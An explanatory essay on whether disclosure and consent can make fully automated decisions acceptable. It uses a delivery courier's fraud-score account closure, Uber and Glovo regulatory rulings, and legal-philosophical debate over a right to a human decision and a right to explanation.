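# Can transparency and consent make a fully automated decision acceptable?

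## What is a fully automated decision, and what would disclosure or consent have to repair?

Automated decision-making is the use of computers to make decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a welfare office pays a benefit, an employer interviews an applicant or a platform keeps a worker on. A decision is fully automated when it takes effect without any human exercising judgement on the individual case. The term in European law is a decision "based solely on automated processing". Such a decision need not involve artificial intelligence, or even a profile of the person. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, gives the example of a speeding fine based purely on evidence from a camera.

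People disagree about what makes a fully automated decision acceptable. Some think it is enough that the people affected know a machine will decide, or have agreed to it. Others think that removing the human does some harm that neither knowledge nor consent can repair, so the process itself has to change. Judging between these views requires a clear idea of what the people affected might object to.

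### The courier and the fraud score

A courier delivers meals through an app. The platform's software compares her routes, delivery times and refund claims with those of other couriers and calculates a fraud score, a number meant to estimate how likely she is to be cheating. One evening, the score passes a threshold, her account closes and she receives an e-mail, which leaves her without work the next morning.

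The software may only have advised on that closure. In that case, an employee received the score, opened the delivery records, perhaps called the courier, and was free to conclude that the score was wrong. Or the software may have closed the account by itself. The Article 29 Working Party illustrated this distinction with an online loan. A person may decide based on a computed profile, or an algorithm may decide and send out the answer "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human".

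An intermediate case is an employee who approves every closure the software proposes without opening a file. The decision is still fully automated, because nobody has judged the courier's case. British law now takes a similar view. According to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and a token gesture or a rubber stamp does not count. For human involvement to count under the European guidelines, as summarised in the law firm Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added.

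Reviewers can also start to rubber-stamp a computer's advice without anyone planning it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives several reasons. Reviewers may lack the time, context or skills to judge the case, the computer's recommendation seems infallible, and following it lets them play down their own responsibility.

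It is hard to tell from the outside whether a company's decisions are fully automated, and courts have found it hard too. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud went to court in Amsterdam. In 2021 the lower court accepted Uber's statement that an "Operational Risk team" took the decisions. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021), it did so because the drivers had not contested the statement, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. On appeal, Uber claimed that staff in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this was much more than a symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*.

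An automatic e-mail is also a poor guide to whether the decision itself was automated. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old who delivered for Glovo in Florence, died after a crash while working. The next day his family read an automatic message telling him that the company had deactivated his account for non-compliance with its terms, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy* (2022) reproduces in part. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, told the Italian data protection authority that an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the system had then sent the message by mistake. If so, a person made the decision and only the message was automated. The reverse is also possible, since a letter from a named manager could announce a closure that no manager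 had considered.

Whether a decision is fully automated also depends on which event counts as the decision. Foodinho told the Garante Privacy that when it suspected fraud, it e-mailed the courier, gave her six days to reply and suspended her account in the meantime. If she replied, staff read her answer and reopened or closed the account. So a human may well be involved in the final closure, but the courier was out of work before anyone had read her reply. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber similarly argues that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it closed no such account permanently without human review. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch regulator still counted the temporary suspensions as automated decisions, because no human took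 part in them and a blocked driver cannot earn. Uber has announced an appeal.

The courier's case is serious because it involves lost earnings. A spam filter also makes fully automated decisions, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, but few people worry about it. A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a decision on credit, work, benefits, care or liberty.

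The courier is the decision-subject, the person the decision is about. The decision-maker is whoever is answerable for the decision. That is the company, however little its staff had to do with the closure, because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, an organisation chose to use the system for that task. But the company may not have made every choice built into the system. Foodinho used a platform that a Spanish company in the same group supplied to all its sister companies. The platform's list of possible reasons for blocking a courier included "Bad rating", which Foodinho said it did not use in Italy.

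### What the company can tell her, ask her and offer her

When the courier signs up, the company can give her prior notice, which means telling her, before any decision is made, that a machine will make it. It can also explain the general rules the system follows. Foodinho's "excellence score", a rating of couriers' recent work, shows what such an explanation might contain. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45% of the score, customer ratings for 33%, work in peak hours for 17% and missed shifts for 5%.

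An explanation can instead cover one person's result, which the general rule alone does not explain. Foodinho scaled each courier's score against the scores of the other couriers in the city, so a courier who knew the weights still could not have worked out her own score.

On the same day the company can ask for her consent. Valid consent is agreement by a competent person that is informed, voluntary and specific enough to change what others may do to that person. Ticking a box may or may not meet that standard. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions on grounds that include express consent. The company can also offer an opt-out, which is a right to refuse the automated process and have the case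 decided another way.

Other measures come only after the account has closed. Notice after the decision tells the courier that a machine made it, but may say nothing more. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, Foodinho's standard messages to couriers whose accounts it had blocked or closed did not mention any right to contest the decision. Contestation is a procedure that lets the subject of a decision challenge it and have it changed. It often leads to human review, in which a person with the information, time and authority to reach a different result examines the case.

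Human review can also come before the closure takes effect, and then the decision is no longer fully automated. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) that decisions like Uber's "should first have been reviewed by a human". Moving the review earlier is a form of redesign, which here means any change in how the company makes its decisions, including choosing not to automate them, as opposed to a change in what it tells couriers or asks them to accept.

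### Six complaints

Suppose the courier says the closure was unfair. She could mean at least six things, and she can believe some of them without believing the others.

- The decision was mistaken. She rode the long way round because the police had closed a bridge, and the software counted the detour as a trick to raise her fee. On the true facts, the company's own rule would have kept her on.
- It was arbitrary. Every fact in her file may be correct, and still the score may have turned on something with no bearing on honesty, such as the model of her phone. Or a colleague with the same record is still riding, and nobody can give a reason for the difference.
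- Nobody heard her side. The company did not know about the bridge because it never asked. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam had the same grievance: they had no personal contact with the company and no chance to speak, as WageIndicator records.
- Nobody answers for it. The help desk refers her to the system, the manager refers her to the supplier, and the supplier blames the data. She wants someone who will stand behind the closure, give reasons for it and take the blame if it was wrong.
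- The company had no right to this power over her. She may grant that the score was accurate and the procedure careful. What she denies is that a company may track her all day and end her livelihood on the result.
- She was treated as a data point. Profiling often infers something about one person from the qualities of others who look statistically similar, as the Article 29 Working Party describes it. The company considered a type of courier, she says, and never considered her.

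A bad-tempered human dispatcher could earn most of these complaints too.

### Permission beforehand and repair afterwards

For this courier, disclosure and consent have to make the decision permissible before the company takes it and remedy any harm afterwards. These are different purposes, and a measure that can serve only one is easily credited with both.

Consent can't repair a decision that has already been made. It works by changing what somebody else may do, so it has to be in place when that person acts. A patient who agrees to an operation makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut. If the surgeon never asked and the patient later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him, or perhaps given up a claim to damages, but he still cut without permission. The same goes for a courier who signs a settlement after her account has been closed. If the company reopens the account on condition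 that she accepts new terms, her acceptance applies only to future closures.

Consent given in advance does not repair the loss a courier suffers from an error, even if she knowingly accepted that risk. If her consent was valid and broad enough to cover mistakes, it made the closure permissible, so the company owes her nothing, but she still goes a week without income.

Notice after the decision can do only the second job. She is already locked out when it arrives, and it cannot give the company a permission it lacked when it acted. She can learn from it why the app will not open, and she can start looking for other work a day sooner. If it comes with an explanation and a way to contest the decision, she may get her account reopened and receive back pay. A bare notice repairs very little, because most of the repair comes from what she can do with it. A notice about one closure also warns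 her, and any colleague she tells, about later ones, so it serves as prior notice for those.

Informed consent depends on notice before the decision. Even a courier whom nobody asks for consent can use that notice to avoid the platform or to photograph closed bridges. Explanation can help before the decision, when the general rules help her decide whether to sign up, or afterward, when the reasons for her own score help her contest the closure of her account. An opt-out spares her the automated process only if she can use it in advance. Redesign changes the decision itself, so it may reduce the need for both consent and repair.

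The question is therefore which of the six complaints disclosure and consent each remove, and under what conditions. A measure removes a complaint only if it takes away the courier's ground for it, not if it merely stops her from complaining. A courier who remembers agreeing to the terms may keep quiet about a mistake, but it is still a mistake. The conditions may matter as much as the measure. Consent that she could have withheld without losing the work might achieve something that forced consent cannot, and an explanation that exposes an error helps her only if somebody with the power to reopen the account will look at it. The Dutch regulator's findings against Uber already suggest that one measure will not remove every complaint. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that the regulator found Uber had breached drivers' right not to be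 subject to automated decisions with significant consequences and, separately, their right to be informed. Better e-mails might have addressed the second breach, but they would not have put a human into the decision.

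## Is anyone wronged merely because no human made the decision?

The Dutch regulator objected that no human had taken part in Uber's suspensions. To test that objection on its own, suppose the courier did cheat, the fraud score was accurate and any competent dispatcher would also have closed her account. Did the company still wrong her by leaving the closure to software? If it didn't, disclosure and consent don't have to make up for the absence of a human, and need to address only faults that human decisions can also have, such as mistakes and bad reasons.

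### Three arguments that it does wrong her

One argument appeals to dignity. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, a law review article on this debate, quotes the scholar Meg Leta Jones: "to treat a human in a wholly computational manner reduces the individual's dignity". Spelled out, the argument might run:

1. A company that decides whether someone keeps her livelihood owes her treatment as a person.
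2. Treating her as a person includes recognising her as one, with a life of her own and something to lose.
3. Software cannot recognise anybody in this sense.
4. So a company that leaves the decision entirely to software withholds something it owes her, even when the decision is correct.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Perhaps the people who run the company can recognise couriers as persons when they design the process, for instance by paying them while a dispute is open. But the argument needs the recognition to come from whoever judges the individual case. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) takes roughly that position in calling for humans to keep the "final say or review" in decisions about credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and essential services.

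Another argument starts from unusual cases. Reuben Binns, an Oxford researcher in computing and law, discusses it as "individual justice", the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits.

1. Justice requires a decision-maker to consider whatever is relevant in a case, including things that no rule foresaw.
2. A rule learned from earlier couriers responds only to the features in its data, according to how they mattered for those couriers.
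3. Only somebody exercising judgement on the case can notice and weigh a relevant feature that the data lack, such as a closed bridge.
4. So removing that judgement denies people individual justice.

The courier who cheated had no closed bridge to report, so it is unclear what she has lost. A defender of the argument could say that she was still entitled to a judge who would have noticed a closed bridge if there had been one, much as a guilty defendant is entitled to a trial. If she was, the argument applies to everyone. Otherwise it applies only to people with unusual cases, and the company can't tell beforehand who they are.

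The argument from responsibility is about what happens afterwards.

1. When a company's decision harms someone, she should be able to find a person who will answer for it by giving reasons, taking the blame and putting it right.
2. Software cannot take blame.
3. If nobody judged her case, nobody can answer for the judgement.
4. So a fully automated decision leaves her without something the company owes her.

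The third premise looks weak here. A manager can answer for the choice of software, the threshold and the result, just as a restaurant owner answers for food she didn't cook. The law professor Frank Pasquale, whom Cox cites on this side of the debate, wants robots and algorithmic agents to be "traceable to and identified with their creators". A company could arrange that without involving a human in any individual decision. The argument is therefore a better case for a right to an answerable person than for a right to a human decision.

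### Huq's reply, in four parts

The most systematic reply is *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) by Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Huq sorts the objections to machine decisions into four groups and concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. He discusses only decisions by the state, mainly in welfare and criminal justice. He expects the case for the right to be strongest there because governments can take away liberty or basic income. A delivery company's duties to its couriers differ from a state's duties to its citizens, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the company.

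Huq argues that every machine decision already involves humans, because people choose the type of model, select and label the training data, adjust the results and maintain the machines. A right to a human decision therefore only makes sense as a right to have a person exercise judgement after the machine has classified the individual.

The first objections Huq considers concern accuracy. People would have reason to insist on human decisions if humans made fewer mistakes, but Huq thinks machines often do better at predictions based on plentiful past data. He cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence, which found that replacing judges' decisions with machine forecasts could cut repeat offending among those released from 20% to 10%. He adds that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by individuals at all. He also describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave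 up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents and returned to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled that lawmakers insist more firmly on a human as the stakes rise, since she sees significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

None of this affects the dignity argument, which applies even if the decision was correct. Huq discusses that argument under the interests of the person whom the decision is about, and he doubts that human deciders respect people more than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank a person in a few minutes, air her failings in public and perhaps take a dislike to her. A machine doesn't judge her in that way, and some people would rather deal with one. Huq calls the wish to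 have a human there at all "little more than an aesthetic preference", and one that the next generation may not share. A person might also want a human decider because humans can show mercy, but nobody has a right to mercy.

The point about humiliation is good, but it only partly answers the dignity argument. It shows that a human decision can be degrading, which is consistent with the argument. The premise was that recognition by a human is necessary, and a contemptuous official fails to provide it, as software does. Huq comes closer to the disagreement in a footnote on T.R.S. Allan, a legal theorist who argues that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part in its procedures as equals. Huq concedes that his legal examples probably can't refute this if it is a basic moral claim about what makes a state legitimate, but he doesn't find it compelling.

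A person may also want a human so that she can supply facts. Huq borrows the case of Catherine Taylor from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and didn't get it, because she failed an automated background check. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Anyone who reads this will want a right to human review. Huq gives several reasons to hesitate:

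- Reviewers add errors of their own. After the US Supreme Court loosened the federal sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some jurisdictions. Studies of probation officers found that the officers made forecasts of reoffending less accurate when they overrode them.
- The wrong people may appeal. Wealth, education or nerve may predict who asks for review better than a genuine grievance does. Huq imagines undeserving "Elizabeth Taylors" alongside the Catherines, and a reviewer who can't tell them apart.
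- New facts may not matter. If the rule is a speed limit of 50, a driver's reasons for doing 60 change nothing.
- Correcting one case leaves the fault in the system, whereas better data or an audit would help everyone after her.

Huq's reasons don't all apply equally well to the closed bridge. The override studies, as Huq reports them, are about forecasting what offenders will do, so they are weak evidence about whether a reviewer can check that the police closed a bridge on Tuesday. A ban on cheating also differs from a speed limit, because whether a detour counts as cheating depends on why the courier took it. Huq's last reason is better, since the company could feed road closures into the software and spare the next courier who meets one. But the next courier may have been delayed by a flood or a customer's wrong address, and a company that waits to add each cause to its data will close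 an honest courier's account each time it learns of a new one.

### A prediction and an accusation

The third family of objections Huq considers concerns how the machine decides. Some critics say the state must act on reasons. Huq answers that it often doesn't. Police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, typically without explanation. He also argues that machine decisions do rest on reasons, which people built into the system before the case arose.

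Other critics say the state must judge people as individuals, not by the group they resemble. Huq answers with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are probably right, but if the screen had been another colour, only the friend would have noticed. Evidence about groups is like the owner's evidence, but Huq accepts it for predictions, just as population statistics justify seat-belt laws.

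Huq is more cautious about using it to establish what somebody has already done. Penalizing people because they resemble cheats, whether or not they cheat, gives them little reason to be honest and fits badly with our practice of blaming people for what they did. He still doesn't think this establishes a right to a human decision, because deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, machines can also use evidence about the individual, and governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions.

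The courier's case falls on the wrong side of this line because the company treated her fraud score as a finding that she had cheated, even though it may look like a forecast. Insofar as the score rests on comparing her with other couriers, it is like the absent owner's belief about the screen. Location data from her own phone would be better evidence, though they show only that she took the detour, not why. So an exception that is marginal for the government uses Huq had in mind may be central for platforms that close accounts over alleged fraud. The exception supports a demand for evidence about the courier's own conduct, but it doesn't settle whether only a human can assess that evidence.

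The fourth family is about effects on society. Removing humans makes power easier to use, so officials may use it more. People may trust machines too readily. Large organisations, which have the data, gain influence over everybody else, and the law may stop developing when nobody has to think about hard cases. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, adds that citizens who hand over moral and political decisions lose practice in making them. Huq sympathises with the worry about power but doubts that individuals separately deciding whether to ask for a human could do much about it. Even if these harms to society occur, they wouldn't show that the company wronged this courier.

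### The right Huq would put in its place

Huq does set limits on automation, based on what the technology can do. He argues that a government shouldn't use machine learning where it has too little past data or nothing suitable to predict. Critics of automated teacher evaluation, for example, say that no well-defined measure captures what a teacher contributes. He also argues that a government shouldn't automate decisions with a moral component. Within those limits, he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He calls a system well calibrated if it doesn't rely on flawed training data and otherwise meets the common standards of its industry. He also wants the system to respect due process, privacy and equality, but leaves the details to other work.

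In statistics, "calibrated" has a narrower meaning. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs among the people who receive it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company estimates each courier's chance of being a cheat at either 10% or 60%, and closes every account that scores 60%.

| | Day couriers | Night couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60%, account closed | 200 (120 cheats, 80 honest) | 500 (300 cheats, 200 honest) |
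| Scored 10%, account kept | 800 (80 cheats, 720 honest) | 500 (50 cheats, 450 honest) |
| Share of closed accounts that were honest | 40% | 40% |
| Share of honest couriers who lost their accounts | 10% | 31% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups. Yet an honest night courier is about three times as likely as an honest day courier to lose her work, because cheating is more common on the night shift. Huq reports the same difficulty with bail tools, where equalising one measure of false positives makes another unequal. He regards this as a problem of equality, which returning the cases to error-prone humans wouldn't solve.

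The table also shows why calibration may not satisfy the courier. Calibration is a property of the whole set of scores, and 280 honest people have still lost their accounts. Huq says that an error alone doesn't show that anyone was wronged, since the standard of proof in criminal trials also allows some wrongful convictions. But a criminal court hears the defendant before it convicts, and it requires far more than a 60% probability. Huq also refers to industry standards, but these give couriers little protection if most platforms treat them badly.

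Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, restated Huq's position in 2024 in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. In his version, people have a claim to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Showing that a machine is biased or hard to understand isn't enough to establish a right to a human decision, since the human may be more biased and harder to understand. Where the machine does better, there is at least a presumptive case against such a right. Coglianese also thinks many people would welcome automation. eBay offers buyers and sellers a fully automated way to settle disputes, and he says customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine decision.

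Losing a job is far more serious than a dispute over a parcel, so the eBay example shows little about what couriers would accept. The comparative test is more persuasive. Under it, a courier who objects to mistakes has no grounds to demand a human dispatcher who would make more of them. But if she objects that nobody heard her, a lower error rate answers her objection only if being heard matters solely as a way to avoid errors, which is the point in dispute.

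### Are human deciders any more open?

The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors have suggested that critics who demand more transparency from algorithms than from people may be applying a double standard. When a human dispatcher explains a decision, we accept her account of what she believed and wanted without inspecting her brain, even though that account may be incomplete or wrong. If that is enough from her, the argument goes, it is unfair to reject a machine because its inner workings are obscure.

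Huq similarly argues that, as a rule, neither humans nor machines are the more opaque decision-makers. Other people's minds are black boxes too, and courts have developed elaborate rules of evidence to deal with them. Investigators have other ways to probe a machine, such as changing one fact in a case and seeing whether the result changes. Designers can also choose a simpler model that is easier to interpret.

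The argument succeeds so far, because an engineer can run the same case through software a thousand times with one fact changed, which I can't ask a dispatcher to do.

This comparison removes any general presumption that humans are easier to understand than software, but it treats both only as mechanisms to inspect. Reasons also serve other purposes. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), giving reasons respects the autonomy of the person receiving them. It also puts pressure on the person giving them, who has to think about colleagues, the prospect of review and, unlike software, a reputation.

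That second function can favour the machine. The same paper describes reason-giving as mainly a tool for restraining human discretion, and a fixed rule leaves less discretion to restrain. The first function is harder to dismiss, although a manager could perform it by giving the courier the reasons for the software's decision. The double-standard argument shows that the courier can't single out the software if the dispatcher is equally obscure, but she may still have a complaint against both.

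### Cox's doubts about both sides

Cox, who teaches law at Fordham University, agrees that the demand for explanation doesn't favour humans, but for a different reason. She says people want an aligned explanation, which is a justification of the decision that matches how the decision-maker actually reached it. She argues that even an honest, unbiased judge will often fail to give one, because judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do. This uncertainty, which she calls normative uncertainty, can remain even when all the facts are known.

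Suppose a judge thinks a strict reading of fairness is slightly more likely to be correct than a lenient one, but believes that being wrongly strict would be much worse than being wrongly lenient. She may reasonably choose the lenient reading. If her written opinion then defends that reading as correct, it justifies the result without describing how she reached it. Real cases are more complicated, but this example shows how sound reasoning could lead a judge to justify a decision without giving an aligned explanation, one that matches her actual reasoning.

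Cox then uses the same uncertainty to argue against Huq and Coglianese. A right to a better decision assumes that we know what "better" means. When we don't, their approach assumes that we should pick an objective in advance and build it into the machine. Cox objects that this ignores the stakes and violates dominance, the principle that we should choose an option that is at least as good on every view we take seriously and better on some. For example, a company might make catching cheats its software's only objective. If two procedures catch equally many, but only one lets couriers reply, that objective gives no reason to prefer the one that does, even if the company's managers think a chance to reply may matter morally.

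She replaces the question "which is better?" with one about the scope of choice: should people settle an uncertain moral question once, with a rule for thousands of cases, or case by case? For self-driving cars, she thinks a general rule is probably appropriate and unavoidable, since nobody can deliberate in the moment before a crash. Courts, however, may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time. She doesn't claim to know the answer in general, and warns that different scopes can produce conflicting results.

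The invented fraud score raises a moral question of this kind. If every account that scores 60% is closed, four in ten of the people who lose their work are honest, and setting the threshold settles whether that is fair for all of them at once. Cox's argument gives the courier a reason to ask for judgement on her own case, but not necessarily human judgement, since researchers are also trying to build systems that are uncertain about their objectives. Cox also notes that machines have recently become able to imitate moral reasoning, which makes Huq's technical limit on moral decisions less secure than it looked in 2020.

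### Three different rights

In much of this disagreement, people conflate different demands. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the machine in favour of a human, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, also distinguishes the right to have a person review a decision from the right to choose human contact, which competing legitimate grounds can override.

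Individual justice mainly supports a right to contest the decision, because a reviewer can consider the bridge after the software has missed it. Huq's evidence about overrides and self-selected appeals counts most directly against this right. Dignity better supports a right to opt out. If some people feel degraded by a machine and others by an official, as Huq suggests, that is a reason to let each of them choose. His observation defeats the case for requiring everyone to face a human, but not the case for an opt-out, which still depends on its cost.

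Excluding machines altogether needs a stronger argument, since it also binds people who would prefer the machine. Exclusion would be justified if automation wronged people in a way they couldn't waive, or if they couldn't choose freely. The role of consent also differs among the three rights. With an opt-out, the use of automation depends partly on whether the courier is willing to accept it, whereas an exclusion applies whatever she agrees to. All three rights become harder to apply when people and machines decide together, as noted in the ICML paper. If a human reviewer reads only another system's summary of the file, it is hard to say whose judgement the courier has received.

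### What is left of the six complaints

If Huq is right, the courier who cheated has no complaint merely because software closed her account. An honest courier can still complain that the decision was mistaken or arbitrary, but her complaint is that the system was badly built. A single error by a good system doesn't wrong her. The fact that nobody heard her matters only as a sign that the system lacked information it should have had. The complaint that she was treated as a data point fails when the system makes a prediction about her, but it has some force when the company accuses her of something. She can still demand that someone answer for the system, but she can't claim that a person should have judged her case.

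If Huq's critics are right, a person who receives an accurate score can still fairly complain that nobody heard her, that nobody answers for the decision and that the company treated her as a data point. The second complaint is the easiest to meet without a human decision, because a manager can take responsibility for what the software does. The other two depend on whether a person can have a claim to someone's attention apart from her interest in the right result. Huq's evidence about error rates can't settle that, and his critics haven't proved that she can. They also object to mistakes and arbitrary decisions, and Cox would add that the same person may hold conflicting views about which decisions those are.

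The complaint about power holds on both views. A courier who disputes the company's right to track her all day and end her livelihood based on the results would make the same objection even if a dispatcher had read her whole file.

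## What can disclosure repair, and what does it leave untouched?

The courier who rode around a closed bridge has one complaint that information might settle. If the company told her which delivery had raised her fraud score, she could send a photograph of the police barrier and ask for her account back. American lenders have had to give refused applicants similar information since the 1970s, and the best argument for disclosure starts with what applicants can do with that information.

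### How a refused applicant gets her loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns somebody down must give specific reasons. Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, doesn't accept the answer that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender has to name the principal reasons, and the regulation comes with a sample form that offers 24 of them, such as "no credit file" and "length of employment". When the system works, it goes roughly as follows:

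1. An applicant's score falls short, and the lender refuses her.
2. The lender's notice gives unpaid debts to other lenders as the main reason.
3. She has never missed a payment, so she asks for her credit file, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her see. It contains a default that belongs to a stranger with a similar name.
4. She disputes the entry, and the credit bureau checks it and deletes it.
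5. She applies again. The same software applies the same rule to the corrected file, and the lender accepts her.

No one at the lender had to judge her case either time. The error was in the data, so once that was corrected, the same fully automated process could give her the right result.

A lender can also give a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lender starts everyone at 50 points, adds 2 points for each $1,000 of annual income, takes off 1 point for each $1,000 of debt and takes off 30 for a recorded default. It lends to anyone who reaches 100. The applicant earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has the stranger's default on her file:

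50 + 80 − 10 − 30 = 90

The lender can truthfully tell her, "With an income of $45,000, you would have got the loan." It could also truthfully say that she would have got it with no debts, or without the default. Somebody who expects a pay rise can use the statement about income. But only the statement about the default would lead this applicant to the mistake, so sending her the income figure, though truthful, leaves the error in place. The figure also holds only while the rule stays the same. If the lender raises its threshold to 110 next year, she could earn $45,000 and still be refused.

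### What people want explanations for

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) identifies three goals behind the demand for explanations. An explanation may show respect for the subject of a decision as a person, help her navigate the process, or let her and others check whether the process is fair and legal.

The credit notice helps applicants work out what to do next, but it is much less useful for checking fairness. Each applicant sees only her own refusal, so she can't tell whether the lender turns down women more often than men with the same finances. The official commentary on Regulation B also lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

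Even a full account of the rules might not settle whether they are fair. Selbst and Barocas point out that people usually judge a rule by whether it makes intuitive sense, but that companies often value machine learning because it finds patterns that defy intuition. The delivery company might reveal that owners of a certain phone are more likely to cheat. The courier would then know the rule but still couldn't tell whether it was reasonable. To judge that, she would need to know how the company built the model, including why it collected phone data and which past cases it counted as cheating.

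The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues for a right based on the two practical goals, finding one's way and checking the process. She sees rights as limits on the discretion of powerful people and institutions. To justify a right, she must show that it protects a weighty and widely shared interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest better, and that the burden is tolerable.

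Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People want a say in the rules they live under, to be able to plan around those rules, and to hold someone to account when a decision goes wrong. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because nobody will tell him the charge or the rules. Vredenburgh's argument covers institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute goods important to justice. One new threat she mentions is platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings drop too low.

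Vredenburgh proposes a right to two sorts of explanation. The courier needs to know the rule and the main reasons for having it so that she can challenge a decision or argue about the rule itself. She also needs to know what generally brings about the result she wants, so that she can plan. One objection is that an explanation simple enough to follow will leave out what matters, while one tailored to each person will cost too much. Vredenburgh responds by requiring only a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help people use it.

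Disclosing a system's method is sometimes enough to expose its fault. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm that looked for people who had earned too much to receive the benefits they claimed. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so the government sends her a bill. Anyone who knows the method can see what is wrong with it without reading the code or her file.

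### The judge who tosses a coin

Disclosure does not help a defendant whose judge decides bail by tossing a coin. Even if the judge announces her method in open court, and he knows he is going to jail because the coin came down tails, she has still wronged him. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, the philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) use this case to show that decision-makers owe people more than disclosure, because people also have a claim on how decisions about them are made.

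They call the matching obligations duties of consideration. Evidential duties govern how a decision-maker finds out the facts about someone, and the authors give several ways to breach them:

- A court could use an accurate test of whether defendants will reoffend, but knowingly uses random scores. Sacco, who is harmless, gets a high score and stays in jail. Vanzetti, who is equally harmless, gets a low one and goes home.
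- A defendant has a long criminal record and a high risk score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused the crimes and that surgeons have removed it. The scoring system has no place for such evidence, and the judge follows the score.
- An employer awards pay rises using a program that, unknown to the employer, adds points for being a man. The employer has a duty to set an employee's sex aside.

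Practical duties govern how a decision-maker uses the facts she has. If an employer has promised a new post to one employee, but the software that fills it gives the promise no weight, the employer has breached a practical duty even if every fact in the file is correct.

Disclosure changes very little in these cases. Sacco would still be in jail after reading a notice that his score was random, and the judge would still have ignored this neurologist even if the court published the fact that its software ignores neurologists. Disclosure might lead somebody to fix these procedures later, but by itself it does not correct the wrong.

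Grant and colleagues do care whether people can understand a model. They object to black boxes, meaning highly flexible models that use a great many inputs and whose rules even experts struggle to state. A company that relies on a black box may be unable to tell whether it is meeting its duties of consideration, so they conclude that in many contexts it ought not to base its decisions on one. The company needs to understand the model to decide properly, before it considers what to tell the courier.

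Their standard is stricter than Vredenburgh's in one respect. A system might treat everyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. Because the name is so rare, a high-level description of the system's rules would omit this rule, but anyone with that name would still have good reason to object.

Deciding bail by coin toss is wrong because the defendant's claim to freedom depends on facts about him that the judge could have looked into. But when several people have equal claims to something scarce, chance may be the fairest method, and an honest account of the draw may be most of what the losers can ask for. New York City matches students with schools using priority rules and random numbers. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) report in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the city doesn't disclose the process to parents or students. A family there could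 accept the lottery and object only to the secrecy.

### Jurors who go home early

Grant and colleagues also defend a duty that no machine could meet, however well it worked or however much its owner disclosed. They imagine software that perfectly predicts a particular juror's vote by applying the same rules to the evidence as the juror would. The court selects its jurors in the usual way, sends them home and uses the software's predictions of their votes to decide the case.

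The models would give exactly the same verdicts as the jurors. The court could even publish a full record of each model's "deliberations", which defendants don't get from real jurors. The authors still think the defendant has lost what they call agential consideration, because no fellow citizen has weighed his claims and taken responsibility for punishing him.

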